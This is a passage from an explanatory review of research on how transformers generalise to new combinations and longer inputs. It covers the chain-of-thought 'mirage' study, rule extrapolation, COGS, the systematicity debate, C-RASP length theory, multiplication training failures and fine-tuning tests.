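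Written steps helped less when one symbol affected the answer in two ways, for example when the shape influenced the second step as well as the first. Red circle and blue square were then no longer interchangeable, even though they gave the same hidden result. Models trained on final answers saw 50,000 of about 61,000 possible combinations but did not fully learn this version in the time they needed for the ordinary task. Much longer training raised accuracy to 96%, but the model still represented the same hidden result differently for different symbols. Written steps improved accuracy but did not fully solve the problem. Chang and colleagues suggest that this difficulty may partly explain why language models have trouble with planning, where one fact often matters at several points.

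These limits apply to learners that can only swap fragments. Chang and colleagues name two other ways to generalise. A model can use a general property of an operation, such as that the order of its inputs doesn't matter, or it can reuse one operation at every step. The chain of modular additions allows both, so a model might need far less data for it than for random tables.

### New sequences of familiar operations

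Chang and colleagues' tasks apply the same operations to different inputs. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) instead tests new sequences of operations. One of its datasets uses operations on strings of letters, such as sorting the letters, keeping only the vowels, and keeping only the most frequent letter.

Two sequences of operations are composition-equivalent if they give the same output for every input. For example, sorting a string and then keeping only its most frequent letter gives the same result as keeping that letter first and then sorting. A benchmark may count the second sequence as unseen even though the model has already been trained on the first, which computes the same function.

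Pruthi and colleagues trained some transformers only on final outputs (direct models) and others on every intermediate result (step-by-step models). They also built a control dataset from random one-to-one lookup tables, in which no two sequences were equivalent. The direct models scored 0% on new sequences of these tables, even with only two operations. The step-by-step models were nearly perfect when the training and test sequences had the same length.

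On the string operations, the direct models' accuracy rose from 4% when no test sequences had an equivalent in training to 70% when all did. Two sequences counted as equivalent if their outputs matched on at least 1% of inputs. With a stricter threshold of 95%, the direct models scored 84% on sequences counted as having no equivalent in training, because many still had a close match there.

Pruthi and colleagues therefore propose counting a combination as unseen only if it computes a new function. By this standard, the chain of modular additions is a weak test of direct answers. Adding 5, 6 and 2 modulo 7 is the same as adding 6, and every longer chain also reduces to adding a single number from 0 to 6. A model that gets a new chain right may have learned to recognise which of these seven functions the chain computes, without carrying out the steps.

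The step-by-step models had a different weakness. They did worse when operations appeared in different positions in the test than in training. Pruthi and colleagues call this a shift in module coverage and measure it as

D = (1/k) Σⱼ Σᵢ P_test(i, j) · log[P_test(i, j) / P_train(i, j)]

where k is the number of operations in a sequence and P(i, j) is the share of sequences with operation i in position j. D is zero if these shares are the same in training and testing. It is infinite if the test puts an operation in a position where it never occurred in training. Accuracy fell steadily as D rose, for both kinds of model.

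Step-by-step models did well only on sequences close to the training length, but changing the length also changed which operations appeared where, and Pruthi and colleagues attribute most of the decline in performance to that. A test of length alone has to keep the positions and pairings of the operations as similar as possible across lengths.

Pruthi and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict the output of computer programs. Accuracy improved substantially when the fine-tuning data contained other programs for the same function, and only slightly when it did not. Replacing the function names with random strings did not change this pattern. However, they could not control the structure of these programs, and they assumed that Llama's pretraining data contained no tasks of this kind. They support this assumption with the model's score before fine-tuning, which is only indirect evidence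 about the data.

### The mirage study

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models to write out their steps and drew a more pessimistic conclusion. They hypothesise that a model's written reasoning reproduces patterns from its training data and fails when a problem differs even moderately from those patterns.

Their main experiments use two operations on short strings of letters. One shifts each letter 13 places through the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. They trained models from scratch and changed one aspect of the test at a time.

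- **Task:** Models scored 100% on familiar pairs of operations. When they had trained on three of the four possible pairs and had to carry out the fourth, they scored 0.01%.
- **Length:** Models trained only on four-letter strings got no strings of two, three, five or six letters right. They tended to add or drop letters to return to the familiar length. Models trained on a single number of operations also failed on other numbers.
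- **Format:** Inserting, deleting or replacing symbols in the question lowered accuracy, and insertion did the most damage. Changes to the letters or operations mattered more than changes to the rest of the prompt.

The written steps and the answers often didn't match. On the new pair in the task experiment, the intermediate step was always right but the final answer was almost always wrong, apparently because the models finished with the most similar pair from training. When models had to apply two operations in the reverse of the order they had learned, every answer was right but every written step was wrong. These two operations give the same result in either order, a property called composition equivalence. With a third operation for which order did matter, reversing the order reduced accuracy to zero.

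The experiments show that these models did not infer the missing combinations. They are weaker evidence that models cannot do so, because training on three pairs of operations does little to push a model towards a general rule. On SCAN, Patel and colleagues obtained almost perfect generalisation by adding more primitives to the training data. Similarly, a training set with only four-letter strings does not show how to handle other lengths. Deleting or replacing the name of an operation can also remove information that even a perfect solver would need, so insertion is the fairer test of format.

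Zhao and colleagues support their view with a theorem. If the loss (the measure of error) is never greater than B, then with probability at least 1 − δ

test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2N)

Here N is the number of training examples, and Δ measures the difference between the training and test distributions, from 0 to 1. The theorem guarantees a small loss when Δ is small but does not imply a large loss when Δ is large. For a combination that never occurs in training, Δ is 1 and the bound is at least 2B. Since the loss cannot exceed B, the bound does not show whether the model will succeed.

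### Does it apply to large models?

The best-known objection, from Goedecke's blog post *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, is that results from a model with about 600,000 parameters may not apply to models with billions. Goedecke also objects that the task requires only computation by a single fixed procedure, whereas a reasoning model considers several approaches and changes direction when one fails. Finally, the study does not compare the models with people, who also reason worse outside their own field.

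Zhao and colleagues partly answer the objection about scale in the current version of their study. They trained models with up to three billion parameters from scratch, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and found similar trends. But the two larger models learned the task from the same kind of narrow data. Their failures show that broad pretraining did not make up for gaps in the fine-tuning data, not how a model would do after varied training in reasoning. The other two objections still apply.

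Other research finds that written steps can extend to new combinations under the right conditions. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, consider a model that has practised each step but never the complete task. They prove that

final loss ≤ (B · w / log 2) · (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_T)

where T is the number of steps, w is the number of tokens in each step, B is again the maximum loss, and L₁ to L_T are the model's average losses on the single steps. If the model is accurate enough at every step, it must also do well on the new combination. The bound still grows with the number of steps, because errors can carry over from one to the next.

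This doesn't contradict the mirage study, because the theorem requires each step to resemble the steps in training, and Liang and colleagues add a penalty for any difference. In the mirage study, the model reads an unfamiliar pair of operations before it writes anything, so even the first step may differ from those in training. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, models trained with written steps could move from short chains to longer ones, and recording the current state explicitly was crucial.

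*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a transformer on problems that required at most four steps, and the model generalised to problems requiring up to 11. There is therefore good evidence that performance depends on the training distribution, but the claim that written reasoning generally fails under moderate shifts in that distribution is too broad.

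### Prompts that cannot occur in training

Sometimes the training data do not determine what a model should do at all. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, illustrate this with a small formal language, a set of strings defined by exact rules. Its strings are ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. They obey two rules:

1. The numbers of a's and b's are equal.
2. No a comes after a b.

The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it cannot occur in training, but a model can still satisfy the first rule by adding "bb". Reizinger and colleagues call this rule extrapolation.

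The training objective does not reward or penalise it. A language model's average loss is

L = −Σ p(x) · log q(x)

where p(x) is the probability of a string x in the training distribution and q(x) is the probability the model gives it. If p(x) is zero, the string contributes nothing. Two models can therefore have exactly the same loss and complete "abaa" differently, and more data from the same distribution would not separate them. This is called non-identifiability: the data do not identify a single model.

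Reizinger and colleagues trained a transformer on this language, and it followed the first rule on 43.7% of the impossible prompts. They then trained two other versions with additional helpful or harmful examples. All three reached the same test loss but followed the rule at very different rates.

A similar problem arises with prompts that are merely rare. If one training string in a million is of some type, increasing a model's loss on those strings by 10 increases its average loss by only 0.00001. A low average loss is therefore weak evidence about how well the model handles rare combinations of skills.

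What the model does in such cases depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, compared several architectures on six formal languages. On the language above, all but a simple linear model followed both rules perfectly on ordinary prompts and had almost the same test loss. On impossible prompts, they followed the first rule at different rates:

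| Architecture | Test loss | First rule followed on impossible prompts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Transformer | 0.022 | 66% |
| xLSTM (a newer recurrent network) | 0.019 | 44% |
| LSTM (an older recurrent network) | 0.019 | 38% |
| Mamba (a state space model) | 0.019 | 30% |

Random completion would follow the rule 15% of the time. The transformer did not do best in every language. In a language where the number of a's must be even, the LSTM followed that rule on every impossible prompt, while the transformer followed it on 7%. But the transformer also followed it on only 16% of ordinary prompts, so its low score on impossible prompts was not simply a failure to extrapolate.

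Mészáros and colleagues also argue that an ideal learner should prefer simple explanations. It would give each explanation a starting weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. An explanation that needs ten more bits than another starts with about a thousandth of the weight. Nobody can compute K in general, so this is a standard for judging learners rather than a usable method.

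The same ambiguity affects the chain of additions. If training contains only chains of one to four additions, "add every number" and "add the first four numbers and ignore the rest" fit the data equally well. The data alone do not require a model to choose the first rule, although most people would consider it simpler and expect a capable model to choose it.

### An ambiguous task in COGS

Jabbar and colleagues show that one of the hard tasks in COGS has this kind of ambiguity. They compare it with an easy task, in which a name such as Paula appears in training only on its own, paired with its logical form. Other names appear in training as both subjects and objects, and the test uses Paula in those positions. In the hard task, phrases such as "on the table" appear in training only inside objects, as in "Emma ate the cake on the table", and the test puts them inside subjects, as in "The cake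 on the table burned".

A transformer trained from scratch scored 98% on the easy task and 0% on the hard one. In ReCOGS, the revised version of the benchmark, the scores were 92% and 1%. Jabbar and colleagues then changed the evidence in ReCOGS:

| Change | Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Give Paula a logical form like a verb's | Paula as subject | 92% | 3% |
| Remove all names from subject position | Paula as subject | 92% | 22% |
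| Add subjects with "beside" phrases only | Phrases inside subjects | 4% | 87% |

Removing the evidence that Paula behaves like other names, or that names can be subjects, made the easy task hard. The hard task became much easier when examples with one preposition were added to show that phrases can occur inside subjects. A pretrained T5 model scored 76% on the hard task without this addition, presumably because ordinary English contains many sentences with such subjects.

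A learner that restricts these phrases to objects is not obviously wrong, since real languages have similar restrictions. English, for example, allows "the cat is asleep" but not "the asleep cat". The original score of zero therefore does not show that transformers cannot represent or learn the construction.

Najoung Kim and Paul Smolensky defended the hard task in 2024 with two experiments on people. They taught adults an artificial language in which adjectives described only objects, and the participants then used adjectives to describe subjects more often than chance would predict. Jabbar and colleagues reply that the adults already knew a natural language, while the models were trained from scratch. They also argue that in one of the experiments it is unclear what participants meant by their sentences. The results are evidence that people make this generalisation, but not that the training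 sentences alone justify it.

### The systematicity argument

One could object that a capable learner should infer a rule from easy cases, so a model that needs examples of particular combinations is limited. This objection goes back at least to 1988, when the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can understand "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" can also understand "Bill introduced Claire to Ann".

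Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) explain the argument in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*. A symbolic system represents the first sentence as a three-place relation, I(a, b, c). Anything that can build this representation can also build I(b, c, a) from the same parts. A neural network might represent each sentence as a whole, so being able to handle one doesn't guarantee that it can handle the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could behave systematically, but they objected that the theory of neural networks does not explain why all human minds do.

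Lake and Baroni replied in *Nature* in 2023 with a method they call meta-learning for compositionality. They trained a standard transformer on many small invented languages, in which some words stand for coloured discs and others for operations such as "repeat three times". For each language, the model receives a few examples and must interpret a new expression containing a word that appears only on its own in those examples. Its weights do not change between languages, so it must infer each one from the prompt. Lake and Baroni reported that the model generalised systematically and concluded that they had met the challenge.

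Goodale and Mascarenhas tested that model further and found three kinds of failure:

- **Similar expressions:** They tried 100 random expressions in the kind of language Lake and Baroni had used for their evaluation. The model interpreted 51 correctly under every assignment of words to colours, and 25 under none.
- **Irrelevant details:** On one expression, accuracy was 16% when yellow was the colour the model had seen only on its own, and 62% when it was green. Shuffling the examples raised these figures to 41% and 73%.
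- **New rules:** Training had included rules that repeat a disc two to eight times. The model could not learn to repeat it once or nine times. When they trained a new model without rules that produce four discs, it could not reliably learn to repeat a disc four times either.

The failures with new rules fit the coverage account, because what the model could learn closely followed its training distribution. The failures with similar expressions and irrelevant colours are harder to explain this way, because the model had trained on the same kinds of rule. Goodale and Mascarenhas expect that people would do better on the new expressions, which is plausible, but they did not test this.

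### Facts and standards

Experiments can settle the factual part of this dispute, which is whether a model handles a given combination of skills, how many examples it needs, and whether people need fewer. Chang and colleagues' exponents, which measure one such need for data, did not improve with model size in the range tested. If the same were true of large language models, scaling alone would not remove their dependence on what the training data covers. Evidence about people is much scarcer, and comparisons are difficult because adults already know a language.

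Other parts depend on the standard one chooses. Fodor and Pylyshyn ask for an explanation of why systematic behaviour is inevitable, which no benchmark score can provide, but a company using a model may need only reliable behaviour. Researchers also have to decide whether a learner may rely on earlier experience or a built-in preference for simple rules. Without either, no learner could choose between rules that fit the training data equally well.

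The objection is strongest where the data support the intended rule well, as Lake and Baroni argued they do in SCAN. Another example is a model that has learned to repeat a disc three and five times but cannot learn to repeat it four times. Such a failure shows a real weakness in learning from limited evidence. The objection is much weaker for the hard COGS task, where nothing in the data indicates that the phrases can occur inside subjects. Anyone who says a model should have inferred a rule therefore needs to identify the training examples that support it and explain why those examples favour it over other rules that fit.

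## Testing for limits of the architecture and of training

Evidence of a model limit has to rule out that better training data would have prevented the failure. It can be a mathematical proof about the architecture, or an experiment in which a model fails at a level its training data covered well. People who say that transformers "can't" do a task may be making any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

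| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Representation: no transformer of a fixed size can solve the task at every length | A proof | A construction that works at every length |
| Length generalisation: transformers learn the task at the lengths they train on, but fail on longer inputs | Near-perfect scores up to the training length and failure beyond it, across model sizes, random seeds and amounts of data | Success well beyond the training length |
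| Training: weights that solve the task exist, but ordinary training does not find them | Failure at a level that is common in the training data, by a network that can hold a solution | Success with longer training or other random seeds |

A failure of length generalisation, where a model fails on inputs longer than those it was trained on, is an extrapolation failure rather than a model limit. It is still evidence about the architecture and the training method if training on more short examples never removes it.

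### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Theorists have proved that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve when their gates can count. Parity is in this class. TC⁰ probably excludes tracking rearrangements of five objects, the earlier example of a task that needs written steps, and working out whether a long logical formula is true.

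Writing intermediate steps removes this limit, because each token the model writes becomes input for the next. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) cites proofs that a transformer with enough written steps can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. Anyone who claims that transformers cannot represent a solution therefore has to say whether the model may write out its steps.

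These proofs establish that suitable weights exist. They do not establish that training on short problems will produce those weights.

### C-RASP and longer inputs

The leading theory of length generalisation uses C-RASP, a small programming language modelled on what transformers do easily. A C-RASP program counts how many positions so far meet a condition, adds and compares these counts, and combines the results with "and" and "not". An extended version also allows limited information about position, such as which symbol came immediately before.

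A C-RASP program can check whether a string has more a's than b's with a single comparison, but no C-RASP program computes parity for strings of every length. A program can check whether the number of ones is 0, 2, 4 and so on up to some maximum, but a higher maximum needs a longer program. Parity is the same task as a chain of additions modulo 2, so one would expect a transformer trained on short chains modulo 7 to have trouble with long ones if it answers immediately, even though it can represent the solution.

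Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved that transformers trained in an idealised way generalise to longer inputs on any task with a C-RASP program. The idealised learner sees every input up to length n/2 and chooses a transformer that fits them all perfectly and is close to the simplest possible by a particular measure. Once n is large enough, the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs up to length n.

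They also proved that some tasks have no C-RASP program. Suppose one person holds the first half of an input and another holds the second half. For any task with a C-RASP program, the first person can send everything the second needs in a message whose length grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Copying an arbitrary string would require sending the whole first half, so it has no C-RASP program, and neither does adding numbers of arbitrary length.

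Huang and colleagues trained small transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. They used eight algorithmic problems and 17 regular languages (sets of strings that a finite automaton can recognise). They found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. The transformers generalised on the tasks with programs and failed on the languages without them. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) has since given an efficient way to decide whether a regular language has a program, and its experiments show the same pattern.

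The theorem guarantees eventual success where a program exists. It does not rule out success at twice the training length where no program exists, so the prediction of failure in that case is based mainly on experiments with small models.

### Retrieval and copying after pretraining

*Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested whether large-scale pretraining overcomes these limits, using ten tasks, each with a mirror image. In the retrieval tasks, the model receives a string and a query symbol and must return the symbol next to the query in the string. For example, with the string "b 4 k 7 m k 2" and the query k, the symbol to the right of the first k is 7, and the symbol to the left of the last k is m. In the copying tasks, the model must repeat a string forwards or backwards.

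| Task, in both directions | C-RASP program? | Prompted models, 10–50 symbols | Fine-tuned GPT-2, 101–200 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve next to a symbol that occurs once | Yes | Fairly good to the right, worse to the left | Perfect |
| Retrieve next to the first of several occurrences | Yes | Poor, and worse to the left | Perfect |
| Retrieve next to the last of several occurrences | No | Poor, and worse to the left | Lower |
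| Copy a string without repeated symbols | Yes | Good forwards, worse backwards | Perfect |
| Copy a string with repeated symbols | No | Near perfect forwards, worse backwards | Lower |

According to the theory, the choice between first and last occurrence should matter, but direction should not. A transformer of this kind reads from left to right, so at each position it can identify a first occurrence by checking whether the symbol has appeared before, but it cannot check whether the symbol will appear again.

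Veitsman and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 and 32 billion) with 1,500 random strings of letters and digits at each length. The prompts included a few worked examples, so this was not a zero-shot test. All the models did better to the right than to the left, and better forwards than backwards. The gap remained when the prompt contained only examples, so the models' handling of words such as "left" cannot explain it.

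Prompted models also copied strings with repeated symbols almost perfectly, although this task has no program. This is consistent with the theory, which concerns inputs longer than those in training, because 50 symbols is short for a model pretrained on web text. Veitsman and colleagues therefore tested paragraphs of about 500 tokens of scrambled placeholder Latin. The models made occasional errors, almost all of which began where one would expect repeated symbols to cause trouble, at a token that appeared more than once in the paragraph with different tokens after it. However, models copied passages of the same length from recent research papers without error, and those passages surely repeated words such as "the". Repetition seems to cause errors mainly when the meaning of the text does not help the model track its position.

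To separate the effects of pretraining and architecture, one study fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on each task. The training strings had up to 100 symbols, and the test strings had 101 to 200. On the tasks with a C-RASP program, accuracy was perfect and the difference between left and right largely disappeared. On the tasks without one, accuracy dropped for both left and right.

Pretraining therefore caused the leftward weakness, and examples could correct it. Veitsman and colleagues traced the weakness to induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and retrieve the symbol after it. Pretraining develops these more strongly than the heads that retrieve the symbol before it, probably because predicting text requires knowing what comes next. Fine-tuning on backward copying strengthened the weaker heads. Disabling them in the fine-tuned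 model reduced its accuracy on backward copying to zero, while disabling the induction heads made no difference.

The study concludes that pretraining does not overcome fundamental limits on length generalisation. The failures that remained after fine-tuning support this, but they occurred on strings longer than those in the training data. The model fitted the training data perfectly on all ten tasks, so at the training lengths it could learn even the tasks without a program. A transformer can copy any string up to a fixed length, for instance by storing which positions correspond, but the size it needs grows with that length. The study did not test whether training on strings of 200 symbols would have fixed the failures at that length.

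Veitsman and colleagues acknowledge further limitations. They fine-tuned only one model, which was not one of those they had prompted. They did not examine any pretraining data, so they do not know which lengths Llama and Qwen had been trained on. It is also unclear whether length generalisation matters in practice for a model trained on very long texts. The theorem covers transformers with absolute position encodings or no position encodings, while Llama and Qwen use rotary encodings. Small models with rotary encodings mostly matched the theory, but they did not generalise perfectly when trained directly to copy strings without repeats, even though that task has a program.

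### Written steps that extend to longer problems

Writing out steps lets a transformer represent far more solutions, but the model also has to produce longer series of steps than it saw in training. Kraus and colleagues prove that this requirement is a serious restriction, since with standard position encodings and a fixed vocabulary, C-RASP programs that write out steps still solve only problems in TC⁰. The theory therefore gives no guarantee for tracking rearrangements of five objects at any length, even though a transformer with written steps can represent the solution.

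The obstacles are closely related to the tasks that defeated the fine-tuned GPT-2. A long calculation often requires copying text with repeated symbols and finding the latest of several values. Kraus and colleagues avoid both by changing how the model writes its steps:

- Signposts give every position its own label, so the model can find a position by its label even if the symbols there repeat.
- Value changes record "0 to 1" instead of just "1". If a value started at 0 and has changed from 0 to 1 three times and back twice, it must now be 1. The model can work this out by comparing counts, without finding the latest entry.

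Under idealised training, a transformer with a vocabulary of signposts that grows with the problem can provably learn to simulate any Turing machine, including on inputs longer than those it was trained on.

Kraus and colleagues trained transformers with 25 million parameters on these formats, using problems up to length 30, and tested them up to length 60. For parity, the model learned to write "even" and "odd" in turn until it had written one more word than there were ones in the input, which requires only a comparison of counts. This worked at twice the training length, while an ordinary step-by-step format failed. With signposts, models tracked rearrangements up to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding value changes improved the results further. These are best-case results, because they report the three best runs for each format, chosen partly by their scores on longer problems.

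Signposts also helped pretrained models without further training. When the worked examples in the prompt numbered the positions, Llama 3.3 70B and two smaller models generally did better at tracking rearrangements and evaluating formulas, especially on longer problems. So a failure with one format of written steps is weak evidence of a limit on written reasoning in general.

### Why ordinary training fails on multiplication

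The clearest evidence of a training limit comes from *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), the study that the University of Chicago article describes. Bai, Pres and colleagues trained a small two-layer transformer from scratch on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers. The model had to give the answer directly, starting with the last digit.

If a₀ and b₀ are the last digits of the two numbers, a₁ and b₁ the digits before them, and so on, then each digit cₖ of the product follows from

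sₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ over all i + j = k

cₖ = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) mod 10

where rₖ₋₁ is the carry from the previous digit. The last digit depends on a single product, a₀b₀. The fourth digit from the end depends on ten, four of them directly and six through the carry.

The model quickly learned the first digit and the last two digits of the answer, and then the third from the end. It never learned the four digits in between. It got 81% of individual digits right but only about 1% of complete answers, and did not improve when training continued for more than four times as long.

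Accuracy was equally low on the training problems, which the model had seen many times, so a coverage gap of the usual kind cannot explain the failures.

The network was also large enough to hold a solution. Bai and colleagues trained the same two-layer design with implicit chain of thought. In this method, the training examples at first include the written calculation, and a few more tokens of it are removed after each pass through the data until only the question and answer remain. The resulting model reached 100% accuracy without writing any steps at test time. Its first layer computed products of pairs of digits and stored them at earlier positions, and its second layer retrieved the products needed for each digit of the answer. The model from ordinary training had not learned to connect the middle digits of the answer to all the digits they depend on.

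Bai and colleagues then tested this explanation by adding the training objective described earlier, which made the model predict the running sum sₖ + rₖ₋₁ at each digit. This sum determines both the digit and the next carry. Accuracy rose to 99%, so the missing connections were very likely the cause.

This is strong evidence that ordinary training on these examples misses a solution that the network can represent, but weaker evidence that ordinary training would fail whatever examples it used. Both remedies gave the model information about intermediate results that the ordinary examples lacked, and the training set contained no smaller multiplications. The theorem by Wang, Nichani and colleagues on easy and hard examples shows that a hard level can be very difficult to learn without easier ones, and Bai and colleagues did not test a mixture of sizes. They mention earlier work in which fine-tuning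 a two-billion-parameter model reached 95%, and they acknowledge that their added objective is specific to multiplication.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty of multiplication to how researchers write the problem. In a single line of digits, the digits that have to be combined are far apart. On a two-dimensional grid of digit products, each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells, and a 321-parameter model that works on neighbouring cells is enough. This is good evidence that multiplication is not hard in itself. But the model and its grid were designed around long multiplication, while a language model has to learn from text in a line.

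### From all lengths to one length

Most of these theorems concern all lengths, or all sufficiently large ones, while a tester observes a failure at one length. A proof that no transformer of a fixed size can solve a task at every length implies that each such transformer fails at some length, but not that it fails at eight steps or at 50. Addition, for example, has no C-RASP program. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which models trained on 15-digit numbers could not add 20-digit ones, but models trained on 30-digit numbers could generalise to 60 digits.

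Chen, Ma and Li (2025) point out in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* that a guarantee of success may apply only once the training examples are impractically long, so experiments would show only failure. They calculate how long the examples must be for an ideal learner to succeed at several kinds of task. To identify a finite automaton with c states, the learner needs all strings up to length 2c − 2, which is 30 for an automaton with 16 states. Yang and colleagues prove that no such formula can exist for C-RASP in general, because the necessary length grows faster than any computable function of the program's size. For transformers with fixed numerical precision, which is closer to real hardware, they prove that a length exponential in the program's size is enough, and that some tasks require it.

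A C-RASP program can compute parity for strings with at most k ones by listing the even numbers up to k, so the theory guarantees that transformers will eventually succeed on this task. In practice, they already fail to generalise at k = 50. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on a bound on the number of training examples needed. The bound grows exponentially with k for this task, but only polynomially for checking whether a string has more than k ones. In the paper's experiments, transformers generalised much better on the second task. The bound is an upper limit, so it is consistent with the failure on parity but does not prove that so many examples are necessary.

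The length of the training examples can matter more than their number. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, show that if two fixed-precision transformers agree on all strings up to some length C, they agree on all strings. For a model trained on N random strings of up to K symbols from an alphabet of s symbols, the error rate on longer strings is at most

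s/(s − 1) · B / (N · a(K))

where B depends mainly on the size of the models, and a(K) is the probability of at least C successes in K independent trials that each succeed with probability 1/s. When K is below C, a(K) is zero and there is no guarantee, however many examples the model sees.

If s is 2 and C is 10, a(10) is about 0.1% and a(20) is about 59%, so doubling the length of the strings reduces the number needed for the same guarantee by a factor of about 600. Beyond that point, making the strings longer helps little, and adding more of them helps more. For a real language model, C would be extremely large, so the formula is useful for understanding the trade-off but not for predicting when a particular model will fail. The formula also fits the result of Tong and colleagues, whose models improved greatly when about 1% of the training paths were slightly longer than the test paths.

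None of these theorems can show that a commercial model fails on chains of eight additions because of its architecture. That would require a bound that applies to eight additions and a model of that size, and that matches the test on whether the model can write out intermediate steps.

### Tools and longer reasoning

A program that computes parity or reverses a list is the same length for ten items as for ten million, so limits on length generalisation matter much less for a model that can run code. Veitsman and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models tended to write code for the retrieval and copying tasks unless told not to, so they instructed the models to solve the tasks themselves.

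Tools do not remove every limit. If the program reads its input from a file, the model only has to write the program. But if the model has to type a long string into the program, it has to copy that string exactly, which is one of the tasks without a C-RASP program. A single wrong symbol can make the answer wrong even if the rest of the program is correct.

Longer reasoning helps only if the model's steps stay reliable. A larger token budget allows more sequential computation, but once the reasoning is longer than any in training, the model also has to generalise to that length. A tester who suspects a limit of the architecture can compare the model's immediate answers, written steps in several formats, and code on the same problems. If only the immediate answers fail, the limit is in what the model can compute, or has learned to compute, in one pass. If written steps fail at a length where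 the model's code succeeds, the model can probably state the right method but cannot carry it out reliably at that length.

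## Adding the missing examples after pretraining

Few people can pretrain a large language model, but many can fine-tune one with open weights, and some developers sell fine-tuning of closed models. A tester can fine-tune a model on examples at chosen difficulty levels and see which failures go away, as Dziri and colleagues did with GPT-3 and multiplication. The fine-tuned model's score is no longer zero-shot, but it can help explain why the original model failed.

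### How to read the result

Suppose again that a model solves chains of up to four additions modulo 7 and fails on chains of eight. The tester fine-tunes separate copies on 64, 256, 1,024 and 4,096 chains of eight, then tests each copy on new chains of eight and of twelve. As a control, the tester fine-tunes other copies on the same numbers of chains with one to four additions, which trains them on the format and the operation but not on chains of eight.

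| Result | Likely explanation | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Short chains alone fix the failure at eight | A test fault, or an ability that the original prompt did not bring out | The model learned a method from the short chains and extrapolated |
| A few chains of eight fix it, and accuracy at twelve also rises | A latent ability, which the model had but did not show | The model learned something new very quickly |
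| Chains of eight fix it, but accuracy at twelve does not rise | A coverage gap, without extrapolation beyond the trained level | The model learned a shortcut that works only at eight |
| Thousands of chains of eight do not fix it | A model limit | Poor training |

No fixed number of examples counts as "few", but 64 is very small compared with the roughly 40 million different chains of eight. A model that solves new chains after seeing 64 cannot have memorised the answers. It either knew most of the procedure already or needed very few examples to learn it.

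If a model succeeds at the level it was fine-tuned on, its architecture can handle that level. Fine-tuned GPT-2, for example, learned to retrieve symbols to the left as well as to the right. Failure is harder to interpret, so the tester should first check accuracy on the fine-tuning examples. If it is low, training has not found a solution even for those examples. If it is high there but low on new chains of eight, the model has memorised examples without learning the method.

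### Why success does not reveal what pretraining contained

How quickly a model learns from added examples doesn't reliably show whether its pretraining data already covered the level. Zeng and colleagues' model quickly learned to handle zero, although its pretraining text contained no digits. A model may also learn slowly even though its pretraining data included examples, if they were too rare to learn from.

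Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 90% chance of quick success if pretraining covered the level and a 60% chance if it did not. A tester who began with even odds should raise the probability of coverage only to 60% after a quick success. The test measures what the model can learn from its present state, which many different pretraining sets could have produced.

### Easy examples and hard questions

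Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, asked how much of the benefit of hard examples a model can get from easy ones. They compared three scores on the same hard questions: zero-shot, after training on easy examples, and after training on hard examples. Their measure is

share of the gap recovered = (easy − zero-shot) / (hard − zero-shot)

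A value of 100% means that easy examples helped as much as hard ones. The main experiments used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and four question sets: school science, high-school and college science and mathematics, general knowledge, and grade-school word problems. Easy word problems took two or three steps, and hard ones took six to eleven. "Training" included putting eight or ten examples in the prompt, fitting a simple classifier to the model's internal states, and fine-tuning a small set of added weights.

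Easy examples usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap. Hase and colleagues suggest that these examples bring out knowledge and skills the model already has, however hard the question is. By the test above, this is the pattern expected of a latent ability.

The measure is relative, so a high value does not mean that the model does well on hard questions. If a model scores 20% on hard questions zero-shot, 29% after easy examples and 30% after hard ones, the easy examples have recovered 90% of the gap, but the model still gets 71% of the questions wrong. The result is therefore compatible with the steep declines Dziri and colleagues found, as Hase and colleagues point out. They also note that the benefit may shrink when training and test questions differ greatly in difficulty.

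### Difficulty rated from models' answers

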